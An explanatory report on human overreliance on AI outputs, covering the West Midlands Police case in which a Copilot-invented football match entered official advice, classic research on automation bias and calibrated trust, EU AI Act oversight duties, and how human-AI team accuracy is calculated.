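# Human-centric design and overreliance on machine learning in AI products: what regulators ask and what the evidence shows

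## Overreliance on automated systems: what it is and where the idea came from

Overreliance on an automated system means following its output when the output is wrong, or failing to act because the system raised no alarm. Engineers and psychologists have studied the problem since at least the early 1980s, first in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. It now concerns makers of artificial intelligence (AI) products such as chatbots and diagnostic software. Regulators increasingly ask those makers for human-centric design, which means designing a product around its users, their work and their ability to judge and control it.

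In a recent British example, from autumn 2025, West Midlands Police advised a safety advisory group, a local body that reviews the safety of public events, about a football match between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. The force classified the match as high risk, and its written advice cited an earlier game between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham that had never taken place. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, first told members of parliament that the error came from a Google search and that the force had not used AI. Al-Monitor's *UK police admit mistakes over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) reported that Guildford admitted in January 2026 that it came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI chatbot. Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* reported that an interviewee had also told the police inspectorate that the error came from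 Copilot, and had called the nonexistent match an "AI hallucination", the usual name for a false statement that a language model generates.

The invented match was not the only error behind the ban on Maccabi's supporters. The inspectorate found eight inaccuracies in the force's advice, including an exaggerated account of disorder in Amsterdam a year earlier. The Irish Times' *UK home secretary has 'no confidence' in police chief* (2026) reported that the inspectorate blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits a view one already holds. A chatbot's error is easier to miss when it agrees with what the reader expects.

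### The terms

Two facts about each case decide how researchers classify it: whether the output was right, and whether the user accepted it.

| | User accepts the output | User rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **Output is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Acting on wrong advice, as the police did, is an error of commission, while missing a problem because the system did not flag it is an error of omission. For example, a nurse who trusts a bedside monitor may overlook a patient whose decline it failed to detect. Errors of omission fit into the table if we treat the system's silence as an output that means "no problem here".

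Automation bias is the human tendency that produces overreliance, and regulators often use the two terms interchangeably. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that automation bias is the only psychological bias the European Union's AI Act names. Companies use their own wordings. Microsoft's notice for Microsoft 365 Copilot, quoted in *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the largest companies respond to AI risks, also covers users who accept incomplete outputs. The study uses "overreliance" more broadly, to include emotional dependence on a chatbot, which is a separate problem.

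Appropriate reliance is harder to define than the table suggests. Suppose a tool is right 95 times in 100 and a user accepts everything. The user is right 95 times, perhaps more often than when working alone, but has not distinguished good answers from bad ones. For this reason, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure the concept, counts reliance as appropriate only if the user can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference.

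In the top left cell, a user who accepts a right answer may have reached it already, in which case the system contributed nothing. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore records the user's own answer before the advice appears, and counts reliance on correct advice only where the user began with a wrong answer and changed it. A companion measure, relative self-reliance, covers cases where the user began with the right answer and then received wrong advice.

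### What machine learning changes for the user

Most of the early research concerned rule-based automation. Engineers write the rules of an autopilot or a plant controller in advance, the same input gives the same output, and wrong outputs usually result from a broken sensor or a situation the rules didn't cover. A machine-learning model extracts statistical patterns from large numbers of examples. Its outputs are estimates, and some will be wrong even when nothing has broken. The errors are also hard to predict. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) described the abilities of leading systems as "jagged" because in February 2026 they could answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science but struggled to count the objects in an image. People tend to assume that success at a hard task implies success at an easier one, and the weak spots change with each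 new model. Users also can't read the vast number of numerical weights that determine an output. A chatbot will generate an explanation on request, but that explanation may not match the computation behind the answer.

A wrong output can also spread further than it used to, because companies now build AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps, into their business processes. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), an agent's mistaken judgement may carry over into the execution and re-planning that follow. The person who receives the final result may never see where the error entered.

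### From control rooms to calibrated trust

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt with process industries and used some examples from the flight deck. A designer who sees the human operator as unreliable will automate as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, usually watching the system and taking over when it fails.

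Automation makes operators less able to take over when something goes wrong. Manual skill fades without practice, so an experienced operator may take over as a near-beginner when the work requires more skill than usual. The operator also lacks the current understanding of the process that people build up while controlling it. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to gain that understanding.

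Bainbridge cited vigilance research from 1950 which found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic alarm can take over the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Operators also lack a standard for judging the computer's decisions, since it was installed because it decides better than they do, and Bainbridge called judging them "an impossible task".

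The paper's advice still applies. Bainbridge wrote that automatic systems "should fail obviously". A language model doesn't do this when it produces a false football fixture in the same fluent prose as a true one. Bainbridge also wrote that if a person must check the details of a computer's decisions, the computer must use methods and work at a speed that the person can follow, even if another method would be technically more efficient.

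Some of the operators Bainbridge described trusted automation too little. At one automated plant, managers had to stay through the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. In 1997 the psychologist Parasuraman and Riley, a researcher at the manufacturer Honeywell, called overreliance on automation "misuse" and the neglect of automation that would have helped "disuse". Misuse leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions, while repeated false alarms are a common cause of disuse.

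When faults are rare, even an accurate alarm can sound mostly for nothing, and designers often build such alarms because they overlook this. Suppose a fault occurs in 1 of every 1,000 checks, and an alarm catches every fault but also sounds in 1 percent of normal cases. In 1,000 checks it will sound about eleven times, and only one of those will be for a real fault. The alarm is 99 percent accurate by the usual measure, but an operator who learns to ignore it will be right about ten times out of eleven. Parasuraman and Riley traced disuse of automation to designers who set the trade-off between false alarms and missed faults without considering the base rate, which is how often the fault occurs.

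Their last category, abuse, occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product of the automation. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. On this view, a user's mistake may result from an earlier design decision, an idea that human-centric design later builds on.

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, explained people's reliance on automation mainly in terms of trust, which they defined as the attitude that an agent will help achieve someone's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They distinguished this attitude from reliance, which is a behaviour that also depends on other factors. For example, an operator may trust a system but not have time to switch it on. A survey in which users report high trust is therefore weak evidence that they follow wrong advice.

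Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities and leads to misuse, while distrust falls short of them and leads to disuse. The designer's goal is therefore to match trust to capability, and raising trust can do harm. Lee and See added two refinements that apply well to modern AI. Resolution describes how far trust changes when capability changes. When resolution is poor, a large difference in capability between two systems changes the user's trust only slightly. Specificity describes whether trust attaches to particular functions or to the system as a whole. Someone who believes a chatbot about past football results because it is excellent at tidying up prose has trust with low specificity.

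### Why people stop checking

Before 2010, researchers mostly treated complacency, in which an operator monitors an automated process too little, separately from automation bias in people who take advice from a decision aid. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and proposed a single model based on attention.

Attention is limited, and checking a machine uses some of it. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, which then moves to the work that seems to need it. Operators have no new reason to check a system that has performed well for months, and Bainbridge had already remarked that they do not monitor such a system effectively. A more reliable product can therefore leave its users less ready for the errors that remain. This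 also explains how an operator can copy a reading into the log without taking it in, since the eyes can be on the display while attention is elsewhere.

Laux and Ruschemeier describe attention as the main explanation for overreliance in the psychological literature, though far from the only one. The factors they list, many of which lie outside the product, include tiredness, conscientiousness, training, workload, interface layout, and whether the person will have to answer for the outcome.

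The mental-shortcut account starts from the observation that people may not check an output even when they could. A mental shortcut, or heuristic, is a rule of thumb that people use instead of weighing the evidence. One example is "the system is usually right", which is sensible most of the time. Lee and See described trust itself as a shortcut that replaces supervision where direct observation is impractical and lets people choose under uncertainty without working everything out.

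Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the University of Pennsylvania use the term "cognitive surrender" for a stronger form of overreliance, in which a chatbot's answer overrides both the user's intuition and deliberation. In one of their experiments, participants who consulted ChatGPT followed its wrong answers about 80 percent of the time, according to Futurism's *Alarming Study Finds That Most People Just Do What ChatGPT Tells Them*. Unlike operators in a crowded control room, the participants had a question in front of them and could choose whether to use the chatbot, so competing tasks seem to be an incomplete explanation for overreliance. Valerio Capraro and colleagues have suggested that access to an AI answer may also lower how confident people need to be before they commit themselves, according to IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain*. Their experiments did not test that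 explanation directly.

Which account is right matters to a designer because the remedies differ. If users are short of attention, a lighter workload or a well-timed alert should help. If they are using a rule of thumb instead of judgement, extra time may change little, and the product has to give them some reason to think. An officer who copies a fixture from a chatbot into a report might be rushed, or might mistake the chatbot for a search engine. Real cases probably involve both causes, and the evidence does not yet show in what proportion.

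Something similar happens when the user is a language model. In *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026), language models audited computer code with the help of notes from an analysis tool, some of them false. False assurances that a safety check existed lowered the detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations, while false alarms never significantly lowered accuracy. In people, false assurances of this kind lead to errors of omission.

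### Human-centred design as an engineering process

Parasuraman and Riley's abuse of automation describes a project run in the wrong order, with the technology first and the operator's job as the remainder. Engineers have a standard process for running it the other way round, under the older name of human-centred design. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose technical standards companies adopt voluntarily, published it as ISO 9241-210 in 2010 and revised it in 2019. The process has four activities:

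1. Study the context of use: who the users are, what they are trying to do, and the conditions in which they work.
2. Specify what those users need from the system.
3. Produce design solutions, from rough sketches to working prototypes.
4. Evaluate the designs against the needs, and return to whichever earlier activity the results call into question.

The standard calls for teams to involve users throughout the design process and to include members with different skills and perspectives. Repeating the process is essential because users seldom behave as designers imagine, and the first prototype mostly serves to reveal this.

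Suppose a police force wanted an AI tool for drafting risk reports. By studying how officers work, the design team would find that they write to a deadline for a committee that assumes somebody has checked the facts. Officers would therefore need to be able to trace every past incident in a draft to a record, so a prototype might link each claim to its source. To test this, the team could insert a match that never happened into a draft, give the draft to working officers, and count how many caught the error. If most missed it, the links would have failed, however accurate the model was on average, and the team would revisit the design or its understanding of how officers work.

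ISO 9241-210 governs how a team works and sets no limit on how often users may follow a wrong output. A team could carry out all of the standard's four activities and never look for overreliance if nobody had listed the ability to notice when the system is wrong as a user need.

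## What regulators mean by human-centric design

Engineers who follow ISO 9241-210 mean something fairly definite by human-centred design, but regulators use nearly the same words for three different ideas. A product can satisfy one while failing another. Some regulators mean that AI should serve human welfare and respect human rights. Others mean that products should be developed with and for the people who will use them. The phrase can also mean that people can supervise an AI system and overrule it. Most of what regulators have written about overreliance concerns this third idea.

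### Human welfare and rights

The aims of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, include the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence" and a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's *Article 1* page. The Act does not define "human-centric", but one of its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles, describes AI as a tool for people that should ultimately increase human well-being.

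The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted AI principles with a similar outlook in 2019. Under the heading "human-centred values and fairness", it asked those who build and run AI to respect human rights, democratic values and the rule of law. When the OECD revised the principles in 2024, it added human agency and oversight to the safeguards it recommends. Japan's government published its *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* in 2019. Under these principles, AI must not infringe fundamental human rights and should extend what people can do. The government also warned against becoming too dependent on AI and recommended education as a remedy.

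Statements like these are hard to turn into design decisions. A free chatbot that answers legal questions for people who cannot afford a lawyer plausibly serves human welfare, but its makers could agree with all of the OECD principles and still not know whether users will notice a false answer.

### Design with and for users

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Health Canada and Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) use the term much as ISO does. Their *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* (2024) describes human-centred design as an iterative process that covers the whole user experience and "involves relevant parties throughout design and development". It links to the ISO standard for more detail.

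The agencies apply the process to the fairly narrow problem of getting the right information to the people who need it. Good practice, in their view, includes telling users about a device's known biases, the ways it can fail, and any patient groups poorly represented in the training data. Makers should also make clear whether the device is meant to inform a clinician's judgement or replace it. The agencies also consider timing. A warning may belong on the screen during a high-risk step or when certain features appear in the input, since few users will remember it from a manual.

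The agencies list greater confidence in the technology and wider adoption as benefits of transparency. Under Lee and See's account of calibrated trust, more confidence is a benefit only if the device's capabilities justify it. The agencies want clinicians to have enough information to assess an output critically, but the principles never mention overreliance. The FDA addressed automation bias in its separate guidance on decision-support software.

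*Statement 10* of the Australian government's technical standard for AI asks agencies to "adopt a human-centred approach". It combines all three ideas. Agencies must identify which human values matter in a given use, such as autonomy or simplicity, and translate them into technical requirements. They must also define how people will oversee the system, including when it should hand control back to an operator. To counter complacency, they should identify situations in which a supervisor might become disengaged and design the system to attract that person's attention. Agencies are only told that they "should" involve users in the design process, which is central to the ISO standard.

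### The performance of the human-AI team

The transparency principles build on an earlier set from the same regulators, the FDA, Health Canada and MHRA's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2021). The seventh of its ten principles matters most for overreliance. It applies where the model has a "human in the loop", meaning that a person takes part in the decision. Under this principle, makers should consider human factors and whether people can interpret the model's outputs, and should focus on how well the human-AI team performs, not only on "the model in isolation".

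The accuracy of software on its own can differ a good deal from the accuracy of people using it. Suppose that software alone finds 90 of every 100 tumours on a set of scans, and that radiologists alone find 85. If the radiologists stop searching the areas that the software left unmarked, they will miss the same ten tumours that it missed. If they also dismiss two of its correct marks, the team will find 88, although the hospital might have expected more than 90. The maker could still truthfully advertise the figure of 90.

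Two other principles apply this idea to testing and to monitoring after release. Principle 8 includes use by the human-AI team among the conditions that tests should cover, along with the clinical environment and important subgroups of patients. Principle 10 addresses the risk that a retrained model may perform worse when the team uses it. The principles do not specify whether the team must do better than the clinician alone, the model alone, or both, and a device could pass one of these comparisons and fail another.

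### Control, and the American framework

In April 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The first of its seven requirements is "human agency and oversight". Under the guidelines, oversight can mean that a person is able to intervene in every decision, which the group thought impossible or undesirable in many cases. It can also mean that a person monitors the system while it runs, or decides when and whether to use it. The group's checklist for developers included a question about safeguards against overconfidence in the system and overreliance on it.

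The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under it, organisations should, among other things, define people's roles in each combination of person and AI system, document their processes for human oversight, and assess whether operators are proficient. According to an appendix on human-AI interaction, AI can amplify human biases in some perceptual tasks and lead to more biased decisions than either the person or the AI would make alone, but a well-organised team can do better than either.

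NIST followed this in July 2024 with a profile for generative AI. It lists twelve risks, including "human-AI configuration", which covers automation bias, overreliance, underreliance and emotional attachment to a system. NIST noted that automation bias can make other risks worse, including confabulation, its word for hallucination. The invented West Ham match is an example of both, since the false fixture did little harm until somebody copied it into official advice.

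The profile suggests that organisations involve end users in prototyping and testing, and track how people and AI perform together once the system is in use. Each organisation chooses which suggestions to follow according to its own risks.

The documents differ in whom they address and in how much force they have:

| Document | Main sense | Addressee | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 1 | Welfare and rights | Everyone whom the Act covers | Binding law, but states an aim and creates no duty by itself |
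| OECD principles (2019, revised 2024) | Welfare and rights | Governments, and those who build or run AI | Not binding |
| Japan's social principles (2019) | Welfare and rights | Government, business and society at large | Not binding |
| Transparency principles of the FDA, Health Canada and MHRA (2024) | Design with and for users | Makers of medical devices that use machine learning | Guiding principles |
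| Good machine learning practice, same agencies (2021) | Design with and for users, measured by team performance | Makers of medical devices that use machine learning | Guiding principles |
| Australia's *Statement 10* | All three | Australian government agencies | Government standard: "must" for most criteria, "should" for involving users |
| EU expert group's guidelines (2019) | Control | Developers, deployers and users of AI | Voluntary |
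| NIST framework (2023) and generative AI profile (2024) | Control | Organisations that build or use AI | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Control | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Binding, with fines, from December 2027 or August 2028 |

### Article 14 of the AI Act

Of these texts, only the AI Act enforces its requirements with fines. Calero Valdez, Heine and colleagues, in *The European commitment to human-centered technology*, put the maximum for most breaches at 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The wording of Article 14, on human oversight, therefore matters more than the wording of the others.

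The article covers only the systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The European Commission's examples include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or credit applicants, or helps control a surgical robot. A general chatbot that an office worker uses to draft a report usually falls outside this class. The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which puts a system on the market, and the deployer, which uses it in its own work. If a software company sells a program that ranks job applicants and a hospital uses it to decide whom to interview, the company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

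Paragraph 1 of the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design and develop high-risk systems, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. A reject button that recruiters never have time to use would be an interface tool, but it would not make their oversight effective.

Under paragraph 2, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both when the system is used as the provider intended and under "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The Act defines that term to include departures from the intended purpose that result from predictable human behaviour. If the company's instructions tell recruiters to read every application but experience shows that many will read only the top ten, there is a good argument that the company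 must plan for that.

Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures in proportion to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. It allows two kinds, and a provider may use "either one or both":

- measures that the provider builds into the system before sale, when this is technically feasible;
- measures that the provider identifies before sale and that the deployer then carries out.

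The company in the example could build in a view of the passages in an application that affected its rank, and a control that lets the recruiter change the order. It could leave the hospital to choose and train the reviewers, or to have a second person look at a sample of rejections. The words "either one or both" seem to allow the company to build in nothing and only send the hospital a list of recommended measures, but paragraph 1 limits this option because the system's design must make effective oversight possible however the parties divide the remaining work.

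Paragraph 4 lists what the people who oversee the system must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies and unexpected performance. A recruiter might need to know that the program handles career breaks badly.
- remain aware of the possible tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on its output.
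- interpret the output correctly. A score of 80 could be a percentile, a probability or an arbitrary number of points.
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely, for instance with a stop button.

A fifth paragraph adds a rule for remote biometric identification, under which two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

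Automation bias enters EU law through the item about remaining aware. Its wording is weak in two respects. The provider must enable awareness, but the Act does not state that users must rely on the system less. The wording also mentions only a "possible tendency", with no indication of how large it is for the product in question. A provider that reads the text narrowly might conclude that adding a sentence to the manual is enough.

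"Remain" suggests a more demanding requirement. A recruiter who read a warning on the first day may have forgotten it after six months of sensible rankings, which is when monitoring is likely to be worst, according to the attention account of complacency. To remain aware, the recruiter would need reminders at useful moments or an interface that keeps the possibility of error visible. The Act gives no examples of either.

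### What the deployer must do

The hospital's duties come from Article 26. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority is easy to overlook. A recruiter who needs a manager's permission to depart from the ranking, and is asked why each time, has the override control that Article 14 requires but little reason to use it.

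Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep any logs it generates that are under their control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act does not mention automation bias or workload, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the oversight measures the provider has indicated. The provider's instructions may therefore be the best way for the law to influence working conditions. But if a provider limited how many applications one person should review in an hour, the deployer's duty to follow instructions would conflict with its freedom to arrange its own staff. It is unclear which would prevail, and a provider that wants to sell software has little reason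 to set such a limit.

### When the high-risk duties apply

Neither article applies yet. Many web pages still give 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems, because that was the date in the original Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the Act, postponed it. According to the European Commission, the amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026. There are now two dates:

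- **2 December 2027** for high-risk uses in the areas that Annex III of the Act lists, such as employment, education, credit scoring, law enforcement and migration;
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that already fall under the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as lifts and toys.

Lawmakers attributed the delay partly to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up the national bodies that will check compliance.

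A system already on the market when the rules begin to apply is covered only if its design later changes significantly. The hospital could therefore buy its ranking program in November 2027 and keep using it without the provider having any Article 14 duties, as long as the design did not change significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same, and this deadline would apply to the hospital if it is a public authority.

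The amendments also let the Commission limit specific requirements, including those of Article 14, for regulated products where existing product law offers equal or better protection. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. Machinery has moved to a separate list in the Act, so its oversight requirements will come through machinery law. Cars and aircraft already had their own regimes. Driver-assistance systems, for example, come under UN Regulation 171.

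Since 2 February 2025, providers and deployers of AI systems, including those that are not high-risk, have also had to attend to the AI literacy of their staff. This could include teaching them that a chatbot can be fluent and wrong. Organisations originally had to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, but the Omnibus weakened this duty, and they now only have to take measures that support its development. The European Parliament and Council expressly stated that organisations need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. They had heard from businesses that the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular.

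### The criticism of an awareness duty

Laux and Ruschemeier have written the most detailed criticism of the clause on automation bias. They first point out that the bias arises in the deployer's organisation, while the duty to enable awareness of it falls expressly on the provider alone. Of the causes they list, the provider controls the design of the system, the interface and the instructions, but the deployer mostly controls workload, training, the working environment and who answers for a bad outcome.

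Laux and Ruschemeier also doubt that awareness of automation bias is the right target. Some measures, such as a lighter workload, reduce the bias without making anyone more aware of it, and a warning can raise awareness without changing behaviour. The European Parliament seems to have had something broader in mind at an earlier stage. In an opinion they quote, it referred to experiments on people who trust AI more than their own judgement, and called for safety by design as well as oversight based on training. The final Act kept the term "automation bias" but left out this explanation.

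The two scholars found no model in European law for making a person aware of a cognitive bias. The nearest precedent they found was in American courts, where reformers have tried to reduce racial and gender bias among judges and jurors. Proposals there include prompts in the work interface that remind people they can be wrong, slower decisions, simpler tasks, and records that reveal patterns over time. These might carry over to AI, but prejudice about a defendant differs from a lapse of attention, and a remedy for one may not help with the other.

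Another objection is that the law singles out one bias, overreliance. A provider worried about fines has a reason to make overseers sceptical, for example by adding a caveat to every output. Overseers may then reject good advice, harming the deployer and the people whose cases they decide. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have accepted this, preferring occasional human error to a shift of decisions towards machines. NIST's profile treats overreliance and unjustified rejection under the same heading, which makes it harder to correct one by causing the other.

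Enforcement may be the most serious difficulty. Awareness is a state of mind, and a court will usually have only one or a few decisions from which to infer it. Suppose a hospital recruiter accepted a ranking that wrongly put a good candidate last. The recruiter may have followed the program without thinking, or may have read the application and honestly agreed. Researchers detect automation bias by comparing many decisions under controlled conditions, and re-creating the hospital's process as an experiment afterward would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the information overseers received or the time stamps on their decisions. It would be difficult to defend a reviewer who approved 200 rankings at four seconds each.

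Even then, an expert needs to know what the right decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier use an example from hiring. A provider states that its system treats groups fairly if each group's selection rate is at least 80 percent of the highest group's rate. Ten women and ten men apply, and the system picks three women and four men. The women's rate is 75 percent of the men's, so the result fails the provider's test, though it would have passed if the system had picked one more woman. An overseer might reasonably decide that the selection was fair, and European courts do not judge discrimination by a fixed ratio. Whether the overseer relied too much on the system depends on the standard of fairness used.

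The scholars also found a gap in how systems are classified. A provider may assess for itself that a system in a listed area poses no significant risk, for instance because it only supports a human assessment, and the system is then exempt from Article 14. Automation bias is a reason to distrust such an assessment, since a tool meant only to support a decision may in practice determine it. The Commission has since partly closed this gap with its draft guidelines of May 2026. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, they state that human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk, because it does not change the system's purpose or area of use. The separate exemption for systems that pose no significant risk remains in the Act.

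### The reply

The best answer to these objections is that the awareness clause is only one part of Article 14. Paragraph 1 requires that people can oversee the system effectively and explicitly mentions the interface, so the law does not neglect design. Laux and Ruschemeier accept much of this. They argue that courts should judge every measure under Article 14, including a warning, by its effectiveness, and that a provider who never checks whether its warnings work has not met this standard. They also think the deployer's duty to provide competence, training and support can plausibly extend to automation bias, to the extent that the deployer controls its causes.

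Enforcement also looks less hopeless from this angle, because a regulator does not have to prove what a recruiter was thinking when making a particular decision. Under the Act, the provider must draw up technical documentation that demonstrates compliance before the system goes on the market. An authority can ask how the company established that people are able to oversee its program effectively. If the company wrote a paragraph in the manual and tested nothing, the authority has a case without finding a single biased decision. This seems to me a stronger means of enforcement than the courtroom scenario suggests, though it depends on authorities asking the question.

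Vague wording can also be defended, because researchers still disagree about what causes automation bias in work with AI and what reduces it. A remedy written into the Act in 2024 could already be out of date when the duties begin to apply. Laux and Ruschemeier would rather put the detail into the technical standards that accompany the law, with a clause requiring providers, and ideally deployers, to follow current research on how people work with AI.

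Data protection law adds a check on what people actually do. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice asked whether the lender's final decision depended decisively on the score, even though a person had the power to decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could comply with both articles of the AI Act, and have staff who are fully aware of automation bias, yet still make decisions that the court would consider automated. British rules on human involvement raise a similar question.

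None of this settles how effective oversight has to be. Calero Valdez and colleagues, who study how people interact with computers, argue that the Act's central terms lack detail because the theory behind them is unfinished. For example, providers must inform deployers about accuracy, but the Act does not specify in how much detail. They also warn against treating users as perfectly rational, since a large amount of information can persuade people to approve a result they have not checked.

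The missing detail may come from the technical standards or from the Commission, which has to issue guidelines on the high-risk requirements. Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reported in May that guidelines on complying with the high-risk obligations would follow those on classification. Laux and Ruschemeier describe testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias as a possible gold standard, but they expect lawmakers and standards bodies to be reluctant to accept the cost. A checklist of known causes and remedies would be cheaper, but a provider could tick off a warning notice without learning whether anyone who reads it catches errors.

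## How human-centric design differs from model-driven design

In model-driven design, developers build a product around the model's measured performance and consider users late or not at all. Warning notices that nobody has tested often come from model-driven projects. Human-centric design starts from the users. Most real projects fall somewhere in between, but the differences are easiest to see in the pure forms.

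### One product, two projects

Suppose two companies each want to make a tool that helps emergency doctors find broken bones on X-rays. The first has an archive of 200,000 labelled X-rays and wants to know how accurately a model can find fractures in them. Its engineers train several models, keep the best, and bring in a designer near the end to decide how the screen should mark a suspected fracture. The second company begins by watching doctors work. Its staff learn that doctors rarely miss a broken thigh bone but often miss small wrist fractures late at night, and that doctors have examined the patient and know where it hurts before they open the image.

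| | Model-driven project | Human-centric project |
|---|---|---|
| Starting question | How well can a model find fractures in these images? | Which fractures do doctors miss, and what would help them? |
| Data collected | Archived images with labels | The same images, plus doctors' unaided readings and what they knew about each patient |
| Target optimised | The model's accuracy | The accuracy of doctor and tool together, allowing for the time that checking takes |
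| Test | The model alone, on images held back from training | Doctors working with and without the tool, including cases where it is wrong |
| Release decision | The model beats its predecessor or the average doctor | The team beats the doctor alone and, if possible, the model alone |

*A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) proposes a framework for such projects based on the rule that the task should determine the AI's role, not the other way around. For the second company, this might mean a tool that looks only at wrists.

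The availability of data tends to push projects toward model-driven design. *Designing AI Using a Human-Centered Approach* (2023), an editorial in an engineering journal, observed that developers usually build machine-learning products where data is plentiful instead of gathering data suited to a particular use. For example, if an archive of X-rays contains thousands of obvious fractures, a model that is excellent at finding them will score well on images held back for testing but tell doctors little they had not already seen. Alex Moehring, an economist who studies how people use AI predictions, suggested in an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that developers could train a system to focus on information its users are not already using. The aim would be "the best possible AI tool for humans", which may not be the one that scores highest on its own.

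The last two rows of the table follow the principle in Good Machine Learning Practice that makers should focus on the human-AI team. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a 2026 review, includes a randomised trial in which breast screening with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.1 without it, and reduced the reading workload by 44.3 percent. Measuring these effects required testing the software together with the people who use it.

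Human-centric testing takes more people and time than model-driven testing. *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images* (Twilt, Saha and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of a prostate cancer tool with its users that needed 61 readers from 53 centres and about four months. A computer can score a model on held-back images in hours and repeat this after every update. European law nevertheless pushes companies towards the human-centric approach. *Legal Provocations for HCI* (Urquhart, McGarry and Crabtree, 2022) examined the 2021 draft of the AI Act and concluded that its requirements on data, testing and oversight would bring human-centred methods into the technical core of AI development.

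### The accuracy of the team

Three numbers are enough for a rough estimate of how well a team will do. Let *a* be the model's accuracy, *r* the share of its right outputs that users keep, and *c* the share of its wrong outputs that users correct. Then:

team accuracy = a·r + (1 − a)·c

The first term counts the cases where the model was right and the user kept its answer, and the second counts those where the model was wrong and the user corrected it.

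Suppose the first company's product, Model A, is right 90 percent of the time. Doctors keep 98 percent of its right outputs but correct only 10 percent of its wrong ones. Together, the doctors and the model are right 89.2 percent of the time (0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.892), which is less often than the model alone.

Model B, from the second company, is right only 88 percent of the time. Doctors again keep 98 percent of its correct outputs, but they correct 60 percent of its errors because the product makes errors easier to spot. Together, the doctors and the model make the right decision 93.4 percent of the time (0.88 × 0.98 + 0.12 × 0.60 = 0.934). Among 1,000 patients, that means about 66 wrong decisions, compared with 108 with the more accurate model.

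The condition for the team to beat the model comes from comparing team accuracy with *a*:

a·r + (1 − a)·c > a

Subtracting a·r from both sides gives:

(1 − a)·c > a·(1 − r)

The left side is the share of all cases in which the user corrects a wrong output, and the right side is the share in which the user changes a correct output to a wrong one. With Model A, doctors correct the output in 1.0 percent of cases and make it wrong in 1.8 percent. With Model B, they correct it in 7.2 percent and make it wrong in about 1.8 percent.

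As a model improves, its users have fewer errors to correct and more right answers that they might wrongly reject. A user who wrongly rejects one in 50 right outputs cannot improve on a model that is more than about 98 percent accurate, even by catching every error.

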